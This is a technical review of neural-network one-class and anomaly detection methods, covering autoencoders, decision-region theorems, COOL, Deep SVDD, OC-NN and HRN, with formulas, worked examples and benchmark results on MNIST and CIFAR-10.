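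Other researchers used autoencoders, then usually called autoassociators. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck trained one on positive examples only, expecting it to copy new positive examples accurately and negative ones badly. They compared their system, Hippo, with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from examples of both classes. In the same year, Petsche, Darken and colleagues at Siemens trained an autoassociator on spectra from healthy electric motors. In laboratory tests, its copying error was small for healthy motors and larger for a motor with a fault. In *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), Hawkins, He and colleagues used the same kind of error to rank database records by how unusual they were.

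### How reconstruction error fails

An autoencoder may also copy outside inputs well, because the training loss covers only in-class examples. A linear autoencoder shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the training points lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the bottleneck holds a single number. The best linear autoencoder stores the average of the two coordinates and outputs it twice.

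| Input | Stored number | Copy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.02 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The point at (100, 100) gets a perfect score despite being far from all the training data, while a point just off the diagonal gets a worse one. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this happens with every linear autoencoder that has reached its lowest loss. Such a network copies a point by projecting it onto the flat surface that best fits the training data. Any point already on that surface comes back unchanged, however far it is from the training data.

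Many modern networks are close to linear outside the training data, even though they are not linear overall. Their units commonly use the *ReLU* function, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. Far enough out in a given direction, no more units switch on or off, and the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on a cloud of points in the plane and found regions well outside the cloud where the networks copied inputs almost perfectly. Sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at 0 and 1, behaved better around a single cloud, but with two clouds the sigmoid network also copied points in a band between them quite well.

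To look for failures on MNIST, they then trained a convolutional autoencoder, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with two numbers in the bottleneck. They decoded a grid of bottleneck values and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but that the network copied with an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, copied a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training digits.

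These comparisons favour the artificial images, because the search considered only images that the decoder could produce from two numbers, and real digits contain details that two numbers can't store. Whether the failures appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and the stage of training. In one case a suspicious region contained slanted 1s, which the network was right to accept. Still, an autoencoder can look reliable on the available inputs and accept a large region of inputs that it should reject, and the training loss doesn't reveal this.

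### Open and closed decision regions

Classifiers have a similar problem. Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* that a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) with sigmoid units can't enclose a cluster if it has no more hidden units than inputs.

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. Let the network accept x when

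Σᵢ aᵢ × sigmoid(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) ≥ threshold

Each hidden unit i depends on the input x only through wᵢ·x + bᵢ. If there are no more hidden units than inputs, an accepted point can move any distance in some direction and stay accepted. When the weight vectors wᵢ are independent, some direction v makes wᵢ·v positive where aᵢ is positive and negative where aᵢ is negative, so moving along v raises every term of the output sum. When they are not independent, some direction is at right angles to all of them, and moving along it leaves the output unchanged.

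Three hidden units are enough to close a region in the plane. Each can switch off beyond one side of a triangle, and a threshold of 2.5 on their sum requires all three to be on. Closing a region in the space of MNIST images takes at least 785 units. Even with enough units, training may not close the region. Gori and Scarselli proved that checking whether a network has closed boundaries is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. They concluded that multilayer perceptrons are "definitely not adequate" where reliable rejection matters.

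*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) extended the result to networks of any depth. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. The proof covers ReLU units and any continuous unit whose output always rises or always falls as its input increases.

Neither theorem limits image detectors much. Many image networks have layers wider than their input. Pixels also have a limited range, so all possible images lie inside a box, and an unbounded region only has to reach the edge of that box. A three on a pure black background is on the edge, because some of its pixels have the lowest possible value. The accepted region could therefore fit the threes closely inside the box and still be unbounded outside it.

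A wide ReLU classifier can enclose a region, but its softmax confidence can still be high far from the data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. The ray from the origin through x eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit is a linear function of α plus a constant. With two logits that grow like 0.3α and 0.1α, the larger one gets a probability of 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Hein and colleagues prove that the highest probability approaches 1 along almost every ray, provided that no two logits have identical slopes in any region. They consider this condition very weak, because it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

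Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only moves the overconfidence further out. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because scaling up an image soon pushes its pixel values out of range. It also doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps around the training points. Far from those points the bumps all vanish, so the softmax gives every class the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes another remedy for ReLU classifiers, which is to add a class designed to dominate the original ones far from the data.

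### The competitive overcomplete output layer

In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) tried to make a network fit closed regions by changing only its output layer. Their *competitive overcomplete output layer* (COOL) gives each class several output units instead of one. The number of units per class, ω, is the *degree of overcompleteness*. With k classes, the layer has ω × k units, and a single softmax runs across all of them.

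In training, each of the ω units for the correct class has a target of 1/ω, and every other unit has a target of 0. The targets add up to 1, so the usual cross-entropy loss applies. For an example of a given class, with outputs p₁ to p_ω from that class's units, it is

loss = −(1/ω) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_ω)

At test time the network multiplies the outputs of each class's units together. The largest possible product is (1/ω)^ω, so multiplying by ω^ω puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1:

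score = ω^ω × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_ω

With ω = 5, the factor is 5⁵ = 3,125. The score depends both on how much of the softmax total the class gets and on how evenly its units share it:

| Outputs of the class's five units | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.00003 |

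Adding the outputs instead would give the first, second and fourth rows the same score. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when all the outputs are equal, so multiplying them gives a lower score when they differ.

The score and the training loss are closely related. Substituting one formula into the other gives

score = exp(−ω × (loss − log ω))

The lowest possible loss, log ω, gives a score of 1. COOL scores an input for a class by the loss it would incur if labelled as that class, so training directly raises the scores of the training examples. A larger ω makes the score fall faster as the loss rises.

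COOL also raises each class's score to a power σ, the class's *softness* parameter. At σ = 0.5, a score of 0.28 becomes 0.53, and at σ = 2 it becomes 0.08, so a smaller σ widens the region above any fixed threshold. Kardan and Stanley suggest choosing σ so that the average score on held-out data matches the accuracy. For example, if the average score is 0.9 and the accuracy is 70%, σ should be about 3.4. They left σ at 1 in all but one of their experiments. In a detector for a single class, changing σ has the same effect as moving the threshold and leaves AUROC unchanged.

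### Why the units might agree only near the data

Kardan and Stanley explain COOL as a competition between units. Near a training example, the outputs of the correct class's units add up to about 1, so one unit's output can rise only if others fall. The gradients used to update the weights therefore pull the units in different directions. According to their account, nothing makes units that start with different weights become identical, and the units divide the input space among themselves. Their outputs match close to the training examples, where the targets require it, and differ elsewhere.

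To test this explanation, they removed the softmax from a network trained on points in the plane. The units of each class then converged, and the network gave high scores far from the data. The softmax does matter, then, but the gradients show that it doesn't drive the units apart. On an in-class example, the gradient for the input to unit i is

pᵢ − 1/ω

For the outputs 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the gradients are 0.2, 0.1, −0.05, −0.1 and −0.15. A training step goes against the gradient, so it lowers the first two outputs and raises the others. On examples of other classes, it lowers the largest outputs most. With the features from the layer below fixed, training reduces the differences between the units on every example it uses, and no term in the loss encourages differences on other inputs.

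The disagreement comes from the random starting weights. Training removes the differences between units only in the directions that the training examples' features occupy, so the original differences remain in the other directions. If all the units of a class started with identical weights, they would stay identical and agree on every input. This fits Kardan and Stanley's practical finding that giving the output layer widely spread starting weights produced enough diversity.

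With a softmax, those surviving differences affect the outputs, because two outputs are equal only if their logits are equal. Five separate sigmoid units would all output nearly 1 wherever their inputs are all large, and such a region can extend to infinity. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, along almost every ray, one of the ω × k outputs of a ReLU network approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. This even helps COOL, because if ω is at least 2, every class then has a unit whose output approaches 0, and so all the products approach 0.

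This argument covers distant inputs but not those close to the class, where the number of dimensions matters. Five units agree perfectly only where four equations hold. Points in the plane have only two coordinates, so the units will rarely agree except where training has made them. For MNIST images and ω = 80, there are 79 equations in 784 coordinates. If all the units agree on an image, the nearby images on which they also agree typically form a surface of 784 − 79 = 705 dimensions. Handwritten threes vary in far fewer ways than that. The competing class can still have a larger share of the softmax on parts of that surface, but agreement among the units can't by itself separate the threes from everything else on it.

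### Training on one class and one outside point

COOL still needs a second class. With only one, it could collapse like an ordinary network, by giving each unit a constant output of 1/ω. Kardan and Stanley therefore add a few artificial negatives:

1. Draw k points from outside the class (k can be 1).
2. Resample them with replacement until there are as many as there are in-class examples.
3. Train a COOL network to separate the two sets.

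When there is only one outside point, the second step copies it thousands of times. The copies give the two classes equal weight in the loss but add no information. Steinwart and colleagues' calculation implies that an ideal classifier would accept every other input where the in-class density is above zero. The outside point therefore prevents collapse, but how closely the accepted region fits the in-class data depends on how the units happen to differ.

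The first experiment used points from a circle in the plane and one arbitrary point outside it. The network had hidden layers of 600 and 200 units and five output units per class. Its in-class score was high close to the training data and low elsewhere, whereas a conventional network trained on the same points did not confine the class to that region. The results are shown as maps of the scores, with no error rate. In a related experiment, the two classes were concentric circles. COOL assigned the middle of the inner circle to neither class, while a conventional network divided the whole plane between them. The effect was weaker in deeper networks, and with five hidden layers COOL sometimes assigned part of the middle to a class.

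For MNIST, Kardan and Stanley trained ten networks, one per digit. Each network had a single negative example, an image of random pixels. They set ω to 80. They ran each test image through all ten networks and chose the digit whose network gave the highest score.

| Ten one-class networks | Accuracy | Rejection rate at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| COOL | 75.7% | About 60% |
| Conventional | 60% | Near zero |

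The accuracies are averages over five runs, and guessing would give 10%. The rejection rate is a detection rate, the share of other digits that a network rejects. It is more relevant than accuracy for a one-class detector, because accuracy depends on choosing the highest of ten scores, which requires a network for every possible digit.

COOL clearly did better than the conventional network, but it was still a weak detector. At a rejection rate of 60%, a network for threes would accept about 3,600 of the 8,990 other digits in the MNIST test set, which contains only 1,010 threes. The conventional network's failure is unsurprising, since a network can separate threes from noise without learning how they differ from eights. Kardan and Stanley also tried ω = 20 and ω = 50 and found that higher values gave a better balance of accuracy and rejection. Measuring that balance requires images of other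 digits, which aren't available in a real one-class problem. Kardan and Stanley didn't test other negatives on MNIST, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the choice of noise image matters. Later researchers trained detectors on much more informative artificial negatives.

### The comparison with the one-class SVM

Kardan and Stanley cite a one-class SVM result from another paper instead of running the method themselves. Jain, Scheirer and Boult reported that accuracy, about 52%, in 2014 for a similar experiment with six MNIST digits. Their experiment used a different number of classes and they gave no rejection rate, so we can't conclude from the comparison that COOL is the better detector.

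A one-class SVM can learn a region of inputs "with a hollow inside", although they also claim that this would be very difficult, if not impossible. Their claim is true only in the space into which the kernel maps the data, where the boundary is a plane. Suppose many training points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. By symmetry, the SVM can give them all equal weights. With a Gaussian kernel of width c = 0.1, the weighted sum is about 0.09 on the circle and 0.00005 at its centre, so a threshold that accepts the training points flags the centre, leaving a hollow. The consistency proof by Vert and Vert also supports this for large samples, because level sets can have holes.

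### Fooling and separately trained networks

Kardan and Stanley tested ordinary classifiers of the ten digits for *fooling*, in which an optimisation procedure produces a meaningless image that the classifier confidently labels as a digit. They made 20 attempts per digit and counted an attempt as a success if the confidence exceeded 99%. All 200 attempts succeeded against a conventional network, usually within a few steps. Against COOL with ω = 10, 47% succeeded, and they took more than 5,000 steps on average. The two networks recognised real digits almost equally well, with accuracies of 99.14% and 99.18%. Random noise never fooled COOL, but the conventional network confidently labelled it as an 8 more than 60% of the time.

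Another experiment, closer to one-class recognition, split the ten classes of a dataset into five pairs, trained a separate network on each pair, and combined the five networks. Every test image belongs to one network's pair and lies outside the other four, so the combination works only if those four give it low scores. This tests rejection without needing a threshold or a second dataset.

| Dataset and network | Conventional: test (training) | COOL: test (training) |
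|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 64.4% (65.5%) | 82.2% (83.3%) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 79.4% (80.5%) | 87.6% (88.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 48.6% (64.2%) | 47.1% (74.3%) |

On MNIST, COOL improved test accuracy as much as training accuracy. When the fully connected COOL network added its units' outputs instead of multiplying them, its test accuracy dropped to 64.9%, so nearly all of that gain came from the multiplication. On CIFAR-10, COOL raised training accuracy by ten percentage points but lowered test accuracy by 1.5.

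Kardan and Stanley attribute the CIFAR-10 result to large differences between the training and test data. But CIFAR-10's test images are a random sample from the same collection as its training images, so the two sets should differ only by chance. A better explanation is that COOL fitted its regions so tightly to the training images that they excluded new images of the same classes. Such a detector raises false alarms, but the plane figures can't show them because their training points cover the whole circle densely. CIFAR-10 images vary much more than digits, so the training examples leave wide gaps.

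### Later tests of COOL

Kardan and Stanley published a conference paper on COOL in 2017, *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks*. Its abstract presents COOL as a way to prevent fooling, gives evidence from a plane figure and MNIST, and doesn't mention one-class networks.

In the same year Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, tested COOL on one-class problems against a one-class SVM and a new method. That method uses an autoencoder that learns to remove noise. During training, it receives an example with random noise added and has to reproduce the clean original. When the noise is small, the change that the trained network makes to an input x is approximately proportional to the gradient of the log-density:

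decoder(encoder(x)) − x ∝ gradient of log p(x)

The network has learned to move noisy inputs towards places where the data are denser. For a standard Gaussian with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the ideal network multiplies every input by 1/1.04. The correction increases with distance from the centre, from zero at the centre to 0.075 at 1.96 and 0.154 at 4. A plain autoencoder with enough capacity could copy all of these points perfectly.

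The correction is also zero at the bottom of a valley in the density, such as halfway between two identical clusters, where the pulls towards them cancel out and the point looks normal. Spigler therefore lowers the score where the network's derivatives indicate that the density curves upwards, as it does in a valley. In a two-dimensional test with three rings, this removed most of the regions wrongly treated as normal, though it can also lower the scores of some valid inputs.

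For the one-class test, Spigler trained on one MNIST digit at a time, used all ten digits for testing and averaged the ten resulting curves:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.964 |
| One-class SVM | 0.952 |
| COOL | 0.753 |

This reverses the ranking that the borrowed 52% figure suggested. COOL had no negative image and only 10 units per class instead of 80, so the test was not an exact replication. Without a negative, nothing in the loss prevents the constant solution, which may have put COOL at a serious disadvantage. Spigler also adjusted the denoising autoencoder's noise level and penalty on large weights for this test, but left COOL's settings as they were in the earlier experiments. Still, the one-class SVM also had no negatives, and it came within 0.012 of the best method.

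The fooling results changed too. These are the success rates of attacks that had to reach 99% confidence on MNIST:

| Experiment | Hidden units | Conventional network | COOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardan and Stanley | Sigmoid | 100% | 47% |
| Spigler | Sigmoid | 91% | 95.5% |
| Spigler | ReLU | 99% | 4.5% |

Spigler attributes the differences mainly to the type of hidden unit. But the two experiments with sigmoid units disagree by a factor of two, and Spigler's networks also had more filters and a different stopping rule. One would expect the low rate with ReLU units if pushing an image towards extreme values makes one output unit dominate and the product collapse. However, the theorem about distant inputs doesn't prove this for images, because their pixel values stay within a fixed range.

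The original accuracy figures for COOL did not show how many real images it would reject along with the fooling ones. Spigler measured this by counting a real image as correctly classified only if its score exceeded the threshold that the attacks had to reach. With a threshold of 99%, the accuracy of the ReLU version of COOL fell from 99.33% to 93.54% on MNIST and from 91.23% to 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST. A conventional network lost less than half a percentage point on MNIST and about two on Fashion-MNIST. COOL's tendency to give fooling images low scores therefore extends in part to real images, as the CIFAR-10 experiment had already suggested.

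Other researchers proposed COOL for a different purpose. *Fool the COOL* presents it as one of several ways to make target recognition in radar images less sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input.

Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, kept the test with separately trained networks but proposed a fitted ensemble, which checks whether networks that solve different versions of a problem agree. With classes A, B, C and D, one network might separate {A, D} from {B, C} and another {A, B} from {C, D}. A can't be more probable than any group that contains it, so the ensemble takes the lowest of those groups' probabilities. If the networks contradict one another on an unfamiliar input, every class gets a low probability. Kardan and colleagues found that a fitted ensemble recognised unfamiliar classes better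 than a conventional ensemble with twice as many networks. However, the method relies on regrouping labelled classes, so it can't be applied to a training set of threes, which has only one class.

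## Training a network to gather the class around one point, since 2018

Kernel SVDD finds the smallest ball around the training data in a space that the kernel fixes in advance. If the kernel places threes and eights side by side, no ball can separate them. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) replaced the kernel with a neural network and trained it to bring the data together. Unlike COOL, their method, Deep SVDD, needs no outside points. Without them, however, collapse is hard to avoid, because the easiest way to bring all the threes together is to send every possible image to the same place.

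### The two versions of Deep SVDD

Let φ(x) be the network's output for an input x. In the MNIST experiments it is a list of 32 numbers. The *centre* c is a fixed point in the same 32-dimensional space. The simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, pulls every training point towards it:

minimise (1/n) × Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) × Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from the centre. The second, *weight decay*, penalises large weights Wₗ in each layer l. With λ at 0.000001, it had little influence in the experiments.

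The soft-boundary version stays closer to kernel SVDD by keeping a radius R:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) × Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) × Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Points inside the ball add nothing to the middle term, so only the points outside affect the weight updates. Training alternates between adjusting the weights for five passes through the data with R fixed and finding the best R for the new outputs.

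Both versions use the same anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

In the soft-boundary version, subtracting R² from the score makes it positive outside the ball and negative inside. Computing a score takes one pass through the network, whereas a kernel method must store its support vectors and compare each new input with all of them.

To bring all the threes close to c, the network has to ignore how they differ, such as in slant and thickness, and respond to what they share. Ruff and colleagues expect other images to lack those shared properties and so land further from c. Training doesn't test this, because the loss only rewards placing the threes close to c.

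### Choosing the centre and the starting weights

Ruff and colleagues prepare the network in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the in-class images.
2. Discard the decoder and use the encoder's weights as the starting weights of φ.
3. Pass training images through φ and set c to the average output.
4. Keep c fixed and train φ on one of the two objectives.

In the Deep SVDD experiments, other centres gave similar results, but a centre near the network's initial outputs made training faster and more reliable. *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) reports a stronger dependence on the centre and describes choosing it through autoencoder pretraining as crucial to performance. Pretraining gives the network features that retain at least enough information to reconstruct an image of a three. The Deep SVDD loss does not reward keeping that information, and a network with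 random initial weights would start with less of it.

### How the network can collapse

Suppose the network is a single unit with output wx + b. Setting w = 0 and b = c makes the output c for every x. The distance term is then zero, its lowest possible value, but the network can't detect inputs from outside the class. Weight decay doesn't prevent this, since it also favours w = 0.

Ruff and colleagues identify three features of a network or its training that permit this.

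If training can move the centre c as well as the weights, a ReLU network can reach zero loss even without biases. When all its weights are zero, the network outputs 0 for every input, and training can move c to 0 to match. If c is instead fixed at a nonzero point, all-zero weights give a loss of ‖c‖².

*Bias terms* allow a network to map every input to a fixed centre c, provided the later layers can reach c. The network can set one hidden layer's weights to zero, so that the layer's output depends only on its biases, and the later layers can then map that constant output to c.

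Bounded activations can act as a bias. A sigmoid unit with zero weights always outputs 0.5, and a weight of 2c in the next layer turns this into c. A tanh unit with zero weights outputs 0, but tanh levels off near 1 for large positive inputs. If one feature is at least 0.5 in every training image, a weight of 20 on that feature makes the tanh unit output almost exactly 1 for all of them. ReLU has no upper limit, so it can't level off in this way.

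Deep SVDD therefore fixes the centre c away from zero, removes all biases and uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. These rules prevent the easiest ways for the network to collapse, but not all of them. For instance, a pixel with the same non-zero brightness in every training image would act as a bias. The loss also still falls as the outputs for all images, whether or not they show threes, move closer to c.

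### What ν controls

In the soft-boundary version, ν limits the share of training points outside the ball, much as it does in the one-class SVM. To see why, hold the network fixed, write dᵢ for the squared distance of training point i from the centre, and let t = R². The part of the loss that depends on t is

t + (1/(νn)) × Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − t)

If m points lie outside the ball, a small increase in t raises the first term at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of m/(νn). The slope is therefore

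1 − m/(νn)

The slope is negative when m is greater than νn, so enlarging the ball lowers the loss, and positive when m is smaller than νn, so the ball should shrink until it reaches another point. At the minimum, at most νn points lie strictly outside the ball, and at least νn lie outside or exactly on its surface. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, the slope is −0.2 when 60 points are outside and 0.2 when 40 are, so the radius settles with about 50 outside.

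This guarantee does not prevent collapse. A collapsed network satisfies both limits because it puts every point on the surface of a ball of radius 0 and none outside it.

### The one-vs-rest experiments

A one-vs-rest test trains a detector on one class of a labelled dataset and treats the other classes as OOD. Ruff and colleagues ran this test for each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 6,000 training images per digit and 5,000 per CIFAR-10 class. Each detector scored all 10,000 test images, which included about nine OOD images for every in-class one. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and reported AUROC for each class.

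Besides the one-class SVM and kernel density estimation, they compared Deep SVDD with three other methods. An isolation forest splits the data at random and looks for points that become isolated after few splits. AnoGAN trains a network to generate in-class images, then searches for the generated image closest to the input. The third was a convolutional autoencoder, scored by its copying error. Averaging their results over the ten classes gives:

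| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-Class Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 0.935 | 0.633 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | 0.555 |
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| AnoGAN | 0.913 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.897 | 0.594 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.869 | 0.649 |

Deep SVDD had a clear lead on MNIST. For threes it reached 0.919, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across seeds, against 0.881 for the one-class SVM. Deep SVDD started from the weights of the same autoencoder it was compared with, and the second stage of training raised the average by about 0.05 on both datasets.

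Ruff and colleagues chose the SVM's kernel width from ten values by measuring performance on a random 10% of the labelled test images. Such labels would not exist in a real one-class problem, and they acknowledge that using them gave the SVM a small supervised advantage. This makes Deep SVDD's lead on MNIST more convincing. The advantage can't explain the tie on CIFAR-10, because kernel density estimation did just as well there with a bandwidth chosen from in-class images alone.

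On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD beat kernel density estimation on seven of the ten classes, mostly by small margins, but lost on deer, frogs and trucks by 0.053, 0.072 and 0.029. Ruff and colleagues note that deer and frog images tend to have similar colours overall, and that most truck images divide into street below and sky above. Simple distances between images easily capture such regularities, but a network built from small local filters may miss them. No method exceeded 0.53 on birds. An average of 0.65 on these photographs therefore reflects colour and layout at least as much as any ability to recognise a kind of object.

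In another experiment, the detectors trained on 780 ordinary images of German stop signs and then had to separate 270 more from 20 *adversarial* ones, which an attack had altered slightly to fool a classifier. One-Class Deep SVDD had the highest AUROC, 0.803, followed by the autoencoder at 0.791, the isolation forest at 0.738 and the one-class SVM at 0.675. With only 20 adversarial images, changing the score of one can move AUROC by up to 0.05, so One-Class Deep SVDD's lead of 0.012 over the autoencoder is too small to mean anything.

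### OC-NN: a one-class SVM with learned features

Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2019), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*, made the corresponding change to the one-class SVM. Their method, OC-NN, first appeared in 2018. It replaces the kernel's fixed map Φ(x) with a hidden layer g(Vx), whose weights V it learns together with the output weights w:

minimise ½‖w‖² + ½‖V‖² + (1/(νn)) × Σᵢ max(0, r − w·g(Vxᵢ)) − r

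As in the SVM, r is the threshold that the output should exceed, and the loss penalizes each training point whose output falls short of it. The inputs to this layer come from the encoder of a pretrained autoencoder, and the encoder continues to train along with the layer.

OC-NN alternates between training the weights by gradient descent with r fixed and computing the best r directly with the weights fixed. If a share q of the training outputs lies below r, the derivative of the loss with respect to r is q/ν − 1, which is zero when q = ν. The best r is therefore the ν-quantile of the outputs, the value that a share ν of them fall below.

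Chalapathy and colleagues illustrate this with outputs of 1 to 9 and ν = 0.33. At r = 3, the outputs 1 and 2 fall short by 2 and 1, so the part of the loss that depends on r is 3/(9 × 0.33) − 3, or −1.99. It is −1.66 at r = 2 and −1.98 at r = 4, so the minimum is at r = 3.

The objective also permits collapse. With sigmoid hidden units, V = 0 makes every hidden output 0.5, so all inputs get the same score and no training point scores below the threshold. Chalapathy and colleagues got their best results with linear hidden units. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so this version amounts to a linear one-class SVM on top of an encoder that keeps learning.

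Their experiments were not purely one-class. They mixed other classes into the training data, unlabelled, in amounts equal to 1% of the class on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and set ν to match the known proportion. Averaged over classes, the results were:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust autoencoder | 0.992 | 0.682 |
| One-Class Deep SVDD | 0.929 | 0.624 |
| OC-NN | 0.924 | 0.612 |
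| One-class SVM | 0.896 | 0.654 |

The robust autoencoder, from earlier work by Chalapathy and colleagues, splits each input into a part it can reconstruct and a remainder that absorbs noise and outliers, which makes it suitable for contaminated training data. OC-NN did no better than Deep SVDD on average, and both did worse than the ordinary SVM on CIFAR-10.

### HRN: penalising the input gradient

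In 2020, Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *HRN*, returned to the simplest idea of all, a network with one yes-or-no output that trains only on "yes" examples. With f(x) as the output before the sigmoid, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−f(x))), which approaches zero if f is large everywhere. HRN adds a penalty on the *input gradient* ∇f(x), which lists how quickly f changes as each pixel changes:

loss = average of log(1 + exp(−f(x))) + λ × average of ‖∇f(x)‖ᵐ

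Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and the exponent m to 12. They also subtract each image's mean brightness from its pixels and scale the image to length 1.

The penalty can't prevent collapse by itself. A large constant f has no gradient, so it makes both terms practically zero. What prevents this is the absence of biases in the network, as in Deep SVDD. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and it follows that

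f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Since x has length 1, f(x) can't exceed ‖∇f(x)‖, so penalizing the gradient also limits the network's output on training images. Because the exponent is 12, the penalty rises steeply, from 0.00002 for a gradient of 0.5 to 0.1 for a gradient of 1 and 13 for a gradient of 1.5. If the gradient points exactly along x, the total loss is lowest at f(x) ≈ 0.88, close to the average gradient of 0.872 that Hu and colleagues measured on MNIST. With ordinary weight decay in place of the penalty, the gradient reached 9.37.

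By the same equation, the output f(x) of a single linear unit with weights w is ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between x and w, so the detector accepts images that point in roughly the same direction as the training images. Hidden units let this direction vary from one region of the input space to another.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on one-vs-rest problems:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
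|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss only | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.553 |
| With normalised images and weight decay | 0.914 | 0.901 | 0.667 |
| With normalised images and gradient penalty | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.713 |
| Deep SVDD, for comparison | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.648 |

Holistic regularisation is named after its gradient penalty, but on CIFAR-10 the penalty helps little unless the images are normalised. Normalisation with plain weight decay is already enough to outperform Deep SVDD there. Hu and colleagues compared 12 methods, and the full method had the best average on all three datasets, although it led the runner-up by at most 0.001 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They chose λ and the exponent on MNIST and kept them for the other datasets, so the results on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are a fairer test.

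HRN also tolerated training data contaminated with other classes. At a noise ratio of 20%, its average score fell to 0.927 on MNIST and 0.704 on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.954 on the adversarial stop signs.

### Changing the loss to prevent collapse

Removing biases limits what a network can learn, so *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) puts them back and instead adds a second term to the Deep SVDD loss, testing two options for that term.

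The first one gives each training image a set of random yes-or-no labels, drawn afresh at every step, and trains an extra linear layer to predict them from φ(x). This is meant to keep the features apart, because a classifier can't separate features that coincide. But fresh random labels can't be predicted, so the best strategy is to output 0.5 every time. This gives an average loss of log 2, and Chong and colleagues saw the loss converge to that value. A collapsed network can output 0.5 as well as any other, so on average this term doesn't penalise collapse and can only disturb the network with random gradients on the way there.

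The second term penalises collapse directly. It measures the variance of each feature within a small batch of training images, averages over the features and charges for any shortfall below a threshold:

penalty = max(0, threshold − average variance)

The threshold starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten every three passes through the data, reaching 0.00001 after 12 passes. In preliminary experiments, a fixed threshold prevented collapse but severely hindered feature learning.

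In both cases, Chong and colleagues keep the weight of the extra term proportional to the ratio of the Deep SVDD loss to that term. This stops either term from dominating early in training, but the protection also fades as the Deep SVDD loss approaches zero, which is when the network is collapsing.

They started from a network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it. In one-vs-rest tests on CIFAR-10, the differences were small:

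| Version | One-vs-rest | Random strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD without biases | 0.679 | 0.857 |
| With biases | 0.677 | 0.851 |
| With biases and random labels | 0.686 | 0.913 |
| With biases and variance penalty | 0.676 | 0.860 |

In the last column, the in-class data were all ten classes, and the anomalies were the same photographs with coloured strokes drawn across them. Random labels helped most there. Restoring the biases alone did almost no harm in either test, so at a low learning rate the ban on biases seems less important than the theory suggests.

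Every version collapsed at high learning rates, including the standard one without biases. In a test on photographs cut into 64 shuffled blocks, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered Deep SVDD's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.58 and the random-label version's from 0.78 to 0.65. These figures come from the best point before each collapse. Finding that point required validation images with known anomalies, which aren't available in a one-class problem.

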